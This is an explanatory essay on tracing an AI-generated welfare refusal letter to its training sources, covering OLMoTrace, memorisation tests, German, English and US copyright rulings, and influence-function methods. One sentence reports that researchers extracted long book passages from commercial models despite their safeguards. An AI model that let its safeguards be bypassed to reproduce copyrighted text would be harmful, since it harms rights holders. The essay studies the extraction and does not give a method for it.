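Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's Russian answers to particular training examples because they had the training data and could search it. The applicant in the benefit case asked for something similar when she asked what material the model relied on, in addition to why the agency refused her. The answer to her question about material depends on what "source" means.

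A source of the letter can be a training document that contains the same words, a training document without which the letter would have been different, or a document that a search program retrieved and the model read while writing. An advice website might contain a sentence identical to one in the letter but have had no effect on it, because the model learned the same phrase from a thousand other pages. A batch of old refusal letters might have taught the model to link missed appointments with refusals without sharing a sentence with the applicant's letter. The sentence that matches the website might have come from official guidance in the prompt.

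An agency that keeps proper records can identify the retrieved documents. Estimating how much training documents influenced an output requires separate methods, which take a lot of computation and give uncertain results. Searching the training data for the output's wording is much easier, and courts have already ruled on such evidence.

### Why a legal decision might need the source

If the letter repeats a paragraph from a commercial legal commentary, the agency may be copying a protected work. If the agency tuned the model on its past decisions, the letter might include another claimant's diagnosis, which would be a misuse of personal data. A search for matching text is the right tool in both cases because the shared words are most of the evidence.

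The third reason is that the parties never saw the training data. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the evidence behind a welfare decision must come from the hearing, and people can answer it only if they know about it. A model's weights depend on billions of documents that neither the applicant nor the official has read. If some of them contributed to the refusal, the argument goes, the agency decided the applicant's case on undisclosed material and should have to find it and show it to her.

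Human judges also use knowledge from outside the record. A judge has a legal education, memories of earlier cases and some idea of what a bad back is like, and the parties don't receive a list of what the judge has read. A judge could not understand a medical report without such general knowledge.

This reply is convincing for the model's command of English and its knowledge of what a physiotherapist does. It doesn't apply to a specific outside fact in the letter, such as the claim about how far people with the applicant's diagnosis can walk, but the agency can ask her to respond to that claim without searching any training data.

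The reply is weaker for material that affects the result but doesn't appear in the letter. Judges also have unspoken assumptions, but a judge who had read a news story about the applicant could disclose it or step aside. The same story might be in a model's training data, and the official who signs the letter would have no way of knowing. Searching the data for the letter's wording wouldn't find the story, because the letter doesn't repeat it. Someone with access to the data could at least search for the applicant's name.

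### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a model's entire training data for passages that also appear in the model's answers. The research institute Ai2 built it for its own OLMo models, the largest of which was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for every phrase would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the training data were just "the claimant can walk", the list would be:

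1. can walk
2. claimant can walk
3. the claimant can walk
4. walk

To look up "can rest", the program finds where it would fall in the list, just before "can walk". No other entry shares a longer opening with the phrase than its neighbours do, so comparing it with them shows that the longest match is "can". Each comparison in the search halves the remaining part of the list, so about 42 are enough for 4.6 trillion entries.

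OLMoTrace looks for matching training text starting from every token in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence. The program then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's test, it keeps 23 matches. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their words fit the question and the answer. Across 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

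The documents it finds are often only loosely relevant. A human expert rated their relevance from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. Ai2 then adjusted the settings using GPT-4o's ratings, which raised GPT-4o's average for the top five from 1.28 to 1.50.

### Why a match does not show the cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace displays "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence that the output is correct. In one of their examples, OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace displays ten documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from a page that words it differently.

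*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, overstates what such matches show when it describes them as identifying memorised content. In its example, a model writes a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, and one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A model that has learned the facts could easily produce those nine words without having memorised any particular page.

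The matching words in a benefit letter may also have come from the official guidance in the prompt, so a tester should first exclude every passage that appears there.

Finding no match also proves little, because changing a few words is enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables, and each new name broke the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. It did better than the rival only on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. If a paragraph in a letter came from an old decision with the name, date and distance changed, the search would find only the fragments between those changes,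 and many other decisions might contain the same fragments.

### Which models this works for

Exact matching requires the full training data. Ai2 publishes it for the OLMo models, but most developers of leading models don't publish theirs, and some release a model's weights without the data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google let anyone download the weights of Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V1 and Gemma 2, but outsiders don't know whether the training data included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books.

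A developer could search its own training data without publishing it. Liu and colleagues say OLMoTrace can work for any model if the model's provider has the full training data. A court could in principle order the provider to search for the sentences in one letter and hand over only the documents that match. The difficulty is more legal than technical, because the rights to explanation described earlier do not entitle the applicant to training documents. An agency that tuned a model on its own past decisions already has those decisions and can search them itself.

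### Testing memorisation from the outside

Without the training data, a tester can still check whether a model has memorised a particular text. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens from the text and checks whether it produces the next 50 word for word. In a more precise version, the tester reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of those 50 tokens and multiplies them together:

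*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, *p* is only about 0.5%. A high *p* for a long passage is therefore unusual unless the model has memorised the text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, and calculated how much of the book such passages covered. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", and chapter headings where it would otherwise have stopped, it generated nearly the whole Harry Potter book, with a similarity score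 of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, so a low average doesn't rule out near-complete memorisation of a particular book. The result also depends on how much of the text the tester provides. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

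The test can show that a model has memorised a text without showing where the model got it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Phi 4 could complete a few passages from one such book. These passages were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible, that also appear on many websites.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also recovered long passages of some books from commercial models despite the models' safeguards, although most attempts produced far less.

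### How long a match must be

A capable model sometimes continues a text correctly just because the next words are predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the same test on text the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended.

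| Length of the continuation | Passages from the training data reproduced exactly | False alarm rate, based on the newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token matches, predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token matches it could explain almost none, and the single newer passage behind the 0.04% turned out not to be new. Researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to count it as memorisation. Many of OLMoTrace's matches are shorter because they stop at the end of a sentence. They can suggest where to look but cannot prove memorisation by themselves.

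Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also give a formula that a court could use to judge a single passage. The tester scores the disputed passage and *N* similar passages that the model has never seen:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose the tester compares a paragraph from a legal commentary with 999 paragraphs published after training, and four of them score at least as high. The *p*-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A tester who claims memorisation only when the *p*-value is 1% or less will do so wrongly in at most 1% of cases. This holds only if the unseen paragraphs are of the same kind as the disputed one, and the other side's expert would probably first challenge how they were chosen. A high *p*-value doesn't rule out memorisation, since the model might still reproduce the text from a different opening.

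Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested whole books for memorisation by comparing each one with a newer book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other passages would each take several times the age of the universe to produce, even at a thousand attempts a second. A model can therefore contain traces of a text that no user will ever see, and copyright law may treat those traces differently from copies in the output.

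People planning copyright lawsuits have already asked about citing a widely discussed study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books after further training of commercial models. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticised the study for counting any match of five consecutive words, such as "two cups on the table". A book of 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book itself, so many matches would occur by chance. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could reveal some of the book's wording. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but a court that accepted the headline percentages could not tell how much of them was due to chance.

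### The Munich rulings

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court became one of the first courts to decide whether a language model contains the text it has memorised. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple requests for a named song's text or refrain. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

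According to the judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, OpenAI objected that the weights only reflect patterns across all the training data, and that nobody can identify a set of numbers that represents one song. It also said that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts several times and setting up a version of the chatbot as an expert on lyrics, and that nearly all the outputs contained errors.

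The court did not require GEMA to locate the lyrics in the weights. It held that memorising the lyrics in the model and giving them to users were both acts of reproduction, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). This approach is sensible because a long and distinctive text that appears on a simple request must be encoded in the weights in some form, even though engineers cannot read it out of them. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

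The same Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno (LG München I, 2026). GEMA's staff and lawyers had prompted Suno with the lyrics, title and style of six songs, without describing the melody, and the outputs resembled the originals. The court held that storing the songs in the model's parameters was itself a reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also store a work imperfectly.

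The Suno evidence was less clear-cut than the ChatGPT evidence. GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four times for "Mambo No. 5", and chose the most striking output for each song. GEMA said that the other outputs were infringing too, and that lyrics determine little of a melody beyond which syllables to stress. GEMA could have tested the claim about lyrics with a comparison like the one Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend, by entering the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training and checking how often the music matched those songs.

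### The English and American cases

The High Court in London reached a different result a week before the first Munich ruling. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

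The judge rejected this. In a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), she described the dispute as being about a product whose making involved copies but which "never contains or stores those copies". She held that such a product is not an infringing copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

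The courts treated the models differently in the Suno ruling and *Getty*, which The Freelance sees as a direct contradiction, but they were also answering different questions. GEMA used outputs in the Munich case to prove that the works were in the model. In London, Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy even if it contained no copy, so the judge did not have to decide what would follow from proof that a model could reproduce a particular photograph.

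Two American rulings in 2025, in lawsuits by authors against Anthropic and Meta, held that training a language model can be fair use, which US copyright law permits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors showed that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Such evidence would have varied greatly from book to book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the models had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff.

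In all these cases the claimants started with a work they knew and asked how it had been used in the model. The benefit applicant has only a letter and doesn't know which document to test. The Munich approach would help her if the letter repeated a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt. A sentence about the 50-metre rule is too short and too common for a court to infer anything from it.

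### The public summary of training content

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed and user data in general terms, and list the internet domains that supplied the most text. For most companies, this means the top 10% of the domains they collected text from. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

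The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their material. It describes the training data as a whole and does not link any document to an output. The applicant might learn from it that the developer had collected text from the advice website that described the old version of her benefit, but not whether the outdated page was included or had affected her letter. If the website was small, the list might not include it.

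## Estimating which training data influenced an output

A training document can share words with the applicant's letter without having affected it. To show that it did affect the letter, an investigator has to work out what the model would have written without the document. A training example's influence on an output is how much the output would have changed if the developer had left that example out of training. Training data attribution tries to estimate this change. As with input attribution, the output has to be a number, such as the probability of the word "refuse".

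### Training the model again

The direct way to measure influence is to leave out one example, train the model again and compare the results. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this the "conceptual gold standard". Suppose the benefit agency tuned its model on 10,000 past decisions, including one to refuse a claimant who had missed an appointment. The developer would repeat the tuning with the other 9,999, give the new model the applicant's file and see whether refusal had become less likely.

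Comparing one model trained with an example to one trained without it is not enough to show whether the example influenced an output, because training is partly random. Two models trained on the same examples in a different order give slightly different outputs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports retraining a small network many times with different single examples left out. The outputs varied so much between runs that the choice of example seemed to make no difference. The effects of leaving out particular examples appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs.

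Researchers can test a document's influence on a small model by retraining the model without that document. Ai2 trained its largest OLMo model on 3.2 billion documents, so testing each one once would take 3.2 billion more training runs. A court might ask a developer to retrain without one suspected document, but if that document was in the pretraining data, the developer would still have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of building the model.

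### A formula that replaces retraining

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if an example were left out of the training data, without retraining the model. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

A model's loss on a training example is a number that measures how badly it predicts that example. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss as low as possible. The gradient of an example's loss is the rate at which that loss changes as each weight changes. At the lowest point of the average loss, the gradients of all *n* examples add up to zero.

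Removing an example takes away its share of the balance, which is 1/*n* of its gradient. The remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the lowest point is now at slightly different weights. The distance to it depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. If the curvature is high, a small move restores the balance, and if it is low, the weights have to move further. The size of the move is therefore the missing gradient divided by the curvature:

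change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of the example's loss)

Multiplying this by the rate at which the output changes with the weights gives the influence function:

change in output ≈ (1/*n*) × (gradient of the output) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of the example's loss)

The formula can be checked on a model with one weight, *w*, fitted to be as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the loss is the squared distance, the best value is their mean, 5. The predicted effect of removing 8 depends on the gradient of its loss, (*w* − 8)², which at *w* = 5 is 2 × (5 − 8) = −6. The curvature of a squared distance is 2, so the inverse curvature is ½. The output is *w* itself, so its gradient is 1.

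change in output ≈ ¼ × 1 × ½ × (−6) = −0.75

The formula predicts a new mean of 4.25, but the true mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of all four examples, and removing 8 removes a quarter of that curvature. With a million examples, this error would be negligible.

The formula's errors are more serious for language models. It assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that, in neural networks, the calculation may describe how the existing model would respond to a small adjustment near its present weights, rather than the effect of leaving out an example. That is useful to a developer who wants to correct the model, but a court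 may want to know what a model trained without the document would have written.

### Fitting the formula to a large model

The curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Researchers instead approximate it from the training gradients, one layer at a time. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models using a method called EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's table from two much smaller ones.

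The size of the gradients is also a problem, because each training example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Gradient projection multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list, while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The developer can store these short lists and reuse them for every new question. Google's TrackStar, a 2024 method for tracing facts to pretraining data, works this way.

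*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the stored gradients further. Li and colleagues indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The most accurate version of the index took up 1,335 gibibytes, and scoring 1,000 of the model's answers against every example took about 14 minutes. At the same rate, an index of 3.2 billion documents would need about 1.2 million gigabytes. Computing the gradients for that index would also take roughly as much computation as training on each document once. Li and colleagues have not tested the method on a full pretraining dataset.

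In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four graphics processors. They measured speed on 512 short sequences of text, so the test doesn't show how accurate the methods are at that size.

### Checking the estimates against retrained models

Researchers usually check influence scores by retraining on random subsets of the data instead of removing one example at a time. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each trained on a different half of the data. For each test passage, researchers add up the influence scores of the examples in each half to predict which copies will do best on it. The test's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders, where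 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was no better than a random order.

As *GRASP* (2026) explains, a high correlation shows only that the predicted effects are in the right order. Their sizes could still be far too large or too small. An expert whose method did well on this test could say that one batch of past decisions probably mattered more than another, but not that it raised the chance of refusal by three percentage points.

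In tests of this kind on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for their method and 0.26 for TrackStar. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature scored 0.06. EK-FAC took 20 hours for 487 questions because it recalculates the training gradients for each batch of questions. Their method took less than five minutes once it had an index.

Retraining larger models on many subsets of the data is too expensive, so Li and colleagues trained them for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the output became more probable. Their method scored 0.99% for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.39% for Apertus-70B, both higher than the scores of the other methods they tried. The test shows that further training on the examples can make the finished model more likely to produce the output, but not that the model would have written something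 else without them.

### Following the training run

Some methods follow the training run. The developer records the order of the examples and the model's state during training, then calculates how skipping an example at one step would have affected every later step. These methods don't assume that training reached the lowest point of the loss. They also apply to the particular model that wrote the letter rather than a typical model trained on similar data, so they come closer to answering the applicant's question. Researchers check the result by repeating the run with the same random choices but skipping the example.

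Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution*, separated the errors in these methods by source. One large error arose because existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Developers now nearly always use AdamW, which also adjusts each step according to earlier gradients. Rewriting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation between the estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. Both results come from the lowest learning rate the researchers tried (the learning rate sets the size of the steps).

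Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow the example. At the highest learning rate, the corrected method reached only 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B. An old benefits handbook that appeared early in a long pretraining run would therefore be especially hard to trace. Rounding and other hardware variation added a small error, which affects even a real replay of training.

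The table compares the best results from these experiments.

| Source | Model | What the researchers left out | Correlation with the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Random subsets of about 233,000 examples | 0.39 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Single examples out of 1,024, with 50 pairs of training runs | 0.40 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Single examples, in a replay | 0.73–0.84 |
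| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | Single examples, in a replay | 0.28–0.67 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 | Single examples out of 512, in a replay | 0.85 |

The replay results are higher partly because a replay removes the randomness of a new training run. The runs were also short, and the one behind the last row had only 16 steps, whereas pretraining a large model takes many thousands. Deng and colleagues provide a way to estimate the error in each score without retraining. Their estimate correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual error. If it also works on larger models, an expert witness could use it to discard the least reliable scores.

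### Invented facts with known sources

Nobody knows the true source of most outputs, so researchers have built tests in which they plant the source. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on invented facts. One task taught it functions that always return the same value, and the other taught it sorting rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. The model could have learned these facts only from the planted documents.

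The researchers then asked about each fact in wording that did not appear in the documents that stated it. If *N* documents stated the fact, a method's recall was the share of them that it ranked in its top *N*. The researchers varied *N* from 1 to 50. In some versions of the first task, they added distractors, which were documents phrased like the question but about something else.

TRAK, which uses projected gradients, saw its recall on the functions fall from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, an ordinary word search, did well throughout because the invented names were easy to find. It would probably do worse on case files and benefits guidance, which share most of their vocabulary.

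Yu and colleagues traced the failures to a few decisive tokens in each document. Standard methods average over the whole document, so hundreds of irrelevant tokens hide the tokens that state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the log-odds loss compares *p* with the combined probability of all other tokens. If the model has learned the fact well and *p* is 99%, the gradient of the usual loss is only 1% as large as that of the log-odds loss. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

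Recall measures whether a document states the fact, not whether leaving it out would change the answer. If 50 documents teach the same fact, a low influence score may be correct for each one. The researchers therefore removed the highest-ranked documents for another set of facts and retrained the model. With the log-odds loss, removing TRAK's choices lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% without it. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The corrected scores were better at finding documents that, as a group, affected the model's answers.

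All of this concerns one-token answers. A refusal letter is far longer, and the reasons it gives may draw on different training documents from the decision itself. Yu and colleagues urge caution about using attribution in areas such as copyright.

### Training the model on its own output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) present a method for whole passages in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. It reverses the usual approach by estimating how training on the output would affect the model's predictions of its training data. The method relies on the hypothesis that influence works in both directions, so if a past decision helped to produce the letter, training the model on the letter should also change how well it predicts that decision.

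One method trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then measures each training example's loss under both copies and ranks the examples by the size of the difference. The method needs no stored gradients, but it has to run both copies over the entire training set for every new output.

Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old books. To test a ranking of training examples, they trained the original model for one step on the top examples and measured how much the probability of the output changed. The ten highest-ranked Wikipedia passages changed it by 78%, compared with 57% for passages found by word search and 9% for random passages. For the books, where style mattered more than facts, the top 20 passages changed it by 471%, versus 104% for word search and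 43% for random passages.

For each of four generated texts, they also retrained a model without the 20, 50 or 100 passages their method ranked highest. These models predicted the texts worse than models retrained without the passages that other methods chose. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four texts, and the training set of books contained only 2 million tokens.

The ranking also doesn't show whether a document made the refusal more or less likely, because it uses only the size of the difference. A past decision could rank first because it made the refusal less likely. A lawyer would need to find out the direction of each document's effect before citing the list.

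### Tracing a part of the model

Researchers can also estimate which training data influenced an internal part of a model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads, parts of the attention system that continue repeated patterns, to training examples. If a text contains "Mrs Silva" and later "Mrs", an induction head makes "Silva" more likely to come next. The researchers changed the influence function to estimate each example's effect on the head instead of on an output.

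They then retrained four small models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, slowed the formation of the heads, and repeating those examples sped it up. Leaving out the same number of random examples made almost no difference, so the scores had picked out examples that mattered. Without the influential examples, the heads formed later but reached about the same strength, so those examples affected the timing more than the final result.

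Many of the most influential examples were computer markup, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. The documents behind a model's ability may therefore have nothing to do with the subject of a court case. Researchers could use the same approach on an internal feature that links missed appointments with refusals, but they would need to check the result by retraining. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the two larger models they studied, which had up to 7 billion weights.

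### A thousand pages with the same fact

Even a perfect estimate of influence can fail to identify a source. Suppose the letter says that applicants must be unable to walk 20 metres. This limit is outdated, but a thousand web pages in the training data repeat it. If the developer leaves out any one of these pages, the model still learns the limit from the other 999. So each page's influence is close to zero, even though the pages together caused the mistake.

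Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance*, prove this for an idealised case in which examples fall into groups and any single member teaches the model everything the group can. If every group has at least two members, leaving out one example changes nothing, so each example has an influence of exactly zero. Real models usually need to see a fact more than once, so one of a thousand pages stating the same fact might have a tiny effect, but it would be very hard to separate from the random variation between training runs.

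Shapley values, which divide an effect among its causes, avoid the zeros. In Bai and Zhi's idealised case, members of a group receive equal shares. If the thousand pages together raise the probability of the 20-metre error from 10% to 90%, each page gets 0.08 percentage points. The shares add up to the full increase, but they don't single out any page, and calculating them exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the data.

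Adding up ordinary influence scores is also unreliable. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that the sum can exaggerate the joint effect of two near-duplicates, because each can have a high score even though adding both to the training data has about the same effect as adding one. The paper corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of examples. In tests on six combinations of data and model, the correction substantially improved predictions of the effect of removing a whole group of examples.

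The effect of the whole group is also what matters to the applicant. To test it, a developer would train the model without all thousand pages and check whether the error disappeared. But someone would first have to find every page, including those that word the limit differently, because any they missed could be enough to teach the model the same mistake.

### "But for" causes

The dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to a training document.

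The test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the harm. If two people separately start fires and either fire would have destroyed a house, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway. Courts hold both liable. They also impose liability when any two of three factors would have been enough, so that no single factor was necessary. A court that followed this approach could still find that some of the thousand pages caused the error, even though each had an influence of zero.

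*FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), decided by the UK Supreme Court, involved far more causes. Some businesses had insurance against interruption caused by a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. The government's response to Covid-19 in March 2020 applied nationwide, so a business could hardly prove that the few cases nearby had made any difference. In one of its analyses, the lower court treated each case of the disease as a "separate but equally effective cause" of the interruption. The Supreme Court held that the policies covered only cases within the radius, but it accepted this reasoning about causation, so the businesses could still claim.

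The reasoning fits redundant training data well, but it would give the applicant little help. The businesses only had to show that at least one nearby case was among the causes, because that was enough for their policies to pay. If a court treated all thousand pages as equal causes of the 20-metre error, the applicant would learn only that the model had picked up the error from the web in general. Many training documents also have only a slight effect, and the law is less settled for minor contributions. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports that when one factor was enough by itself and another was neither necessary nor sufficient, courts treat the lesser factor inconsistently.

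### What the list would prove about copying

The value of a list of influential documents depends on the complaint. In a copyright case, a developer might retrain the model without the claimant's book and argue that the book was not the cause because the new model still produces the disputed passage. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls this argument "tempting but incorrect", because the training data may contain other copies of the book or works derived from it, which the developer would also have to remove. The claimant could argue the opposite, that the book was the cause because the passage disappears without it. This argument is stronger but also flawed, since a new training run can produce a different output by chance. Repeating the training many times would answer that objection, but few claimants could afford it.

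*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes adding a test to existing copyright rules, based on whether the model could still have produced the output if the work had been absent from training. Influence would then matter in itself, whereas existing law considers whether the output is substantially similar to the work. Similarity and influence can differ. *Computational Copyright* (2023) compared three computational measures of musical similarity with the results of retraining music models on different subsets of the data. All three measures had correlations close to zero with the actual influence of the training pieces.

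A judge deciding a copying claim would learn more from a long passage in the output that matches the work, or from a test of whether the model has memorised the work, than from a list of documents estimated to have influenced the output. The list could suggest which works to compare with the output when nobody knows where to start.

### What it would prove about bias

A complaint about bias concerns a general tendency, such as refusing people who missed appointments, so tracing the training data behind one letter may give a poor answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that influence scores for a single output favour examples with similar wording. The highest-scoring examples for the applicant's letter might be other letters about walking distance, even if the model had learned to penalise missed appointments from unrelated files.

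Kowal and colleagues instead estimate each example's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, with harmful material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Another model rated how "evil" the results were. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, the trait became much weaker, and their method did better than ordinary influence functions. An agency could similarly rank its past decisions by their effect on how the model represents missed appointments. This would be harder, because a bias in real files is likely to be weaker than one in a half-harmful dataset.

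Bias can also be spread across too many documents for a list of the most influential ones to help. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic language to its training data. Leaving out the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers reduced toxicity much more by penalising small clusters of tokens during training, because the harmful material was often a few words in an otherwise harmless document.

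The applicant can show that the model is biased without any of this, by having someone vary her file and count the refusals. The training data becomes relevant when a court must decide who should correct the bias. If retraining without a set of the agency's past decisions removes the bias, the agency can fix the model itself and cannot easily blame the vendor. If the bias remains, it probably comes from the pretraining data, which only the vendor can change.

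### What it would prove about a factual error

A judge can tell whether the letter gives the wrong walking limit by comparing it with the statute, and can check the claim about how far people with the applicant's diagnosis can walk against medical evidence. Neither check requires a list of training documents.

A list might still help the agency find the source and stop the error from recurring. But influential documents often don't state the fact in question. Matlin and colleagues describe research on tracing facts in which some of the influential examples supported an answer only by reinforcing certain names or relationships in the model. The top-ranked page for the 20-metre error could be a general article about mobility tests that gives no limit.

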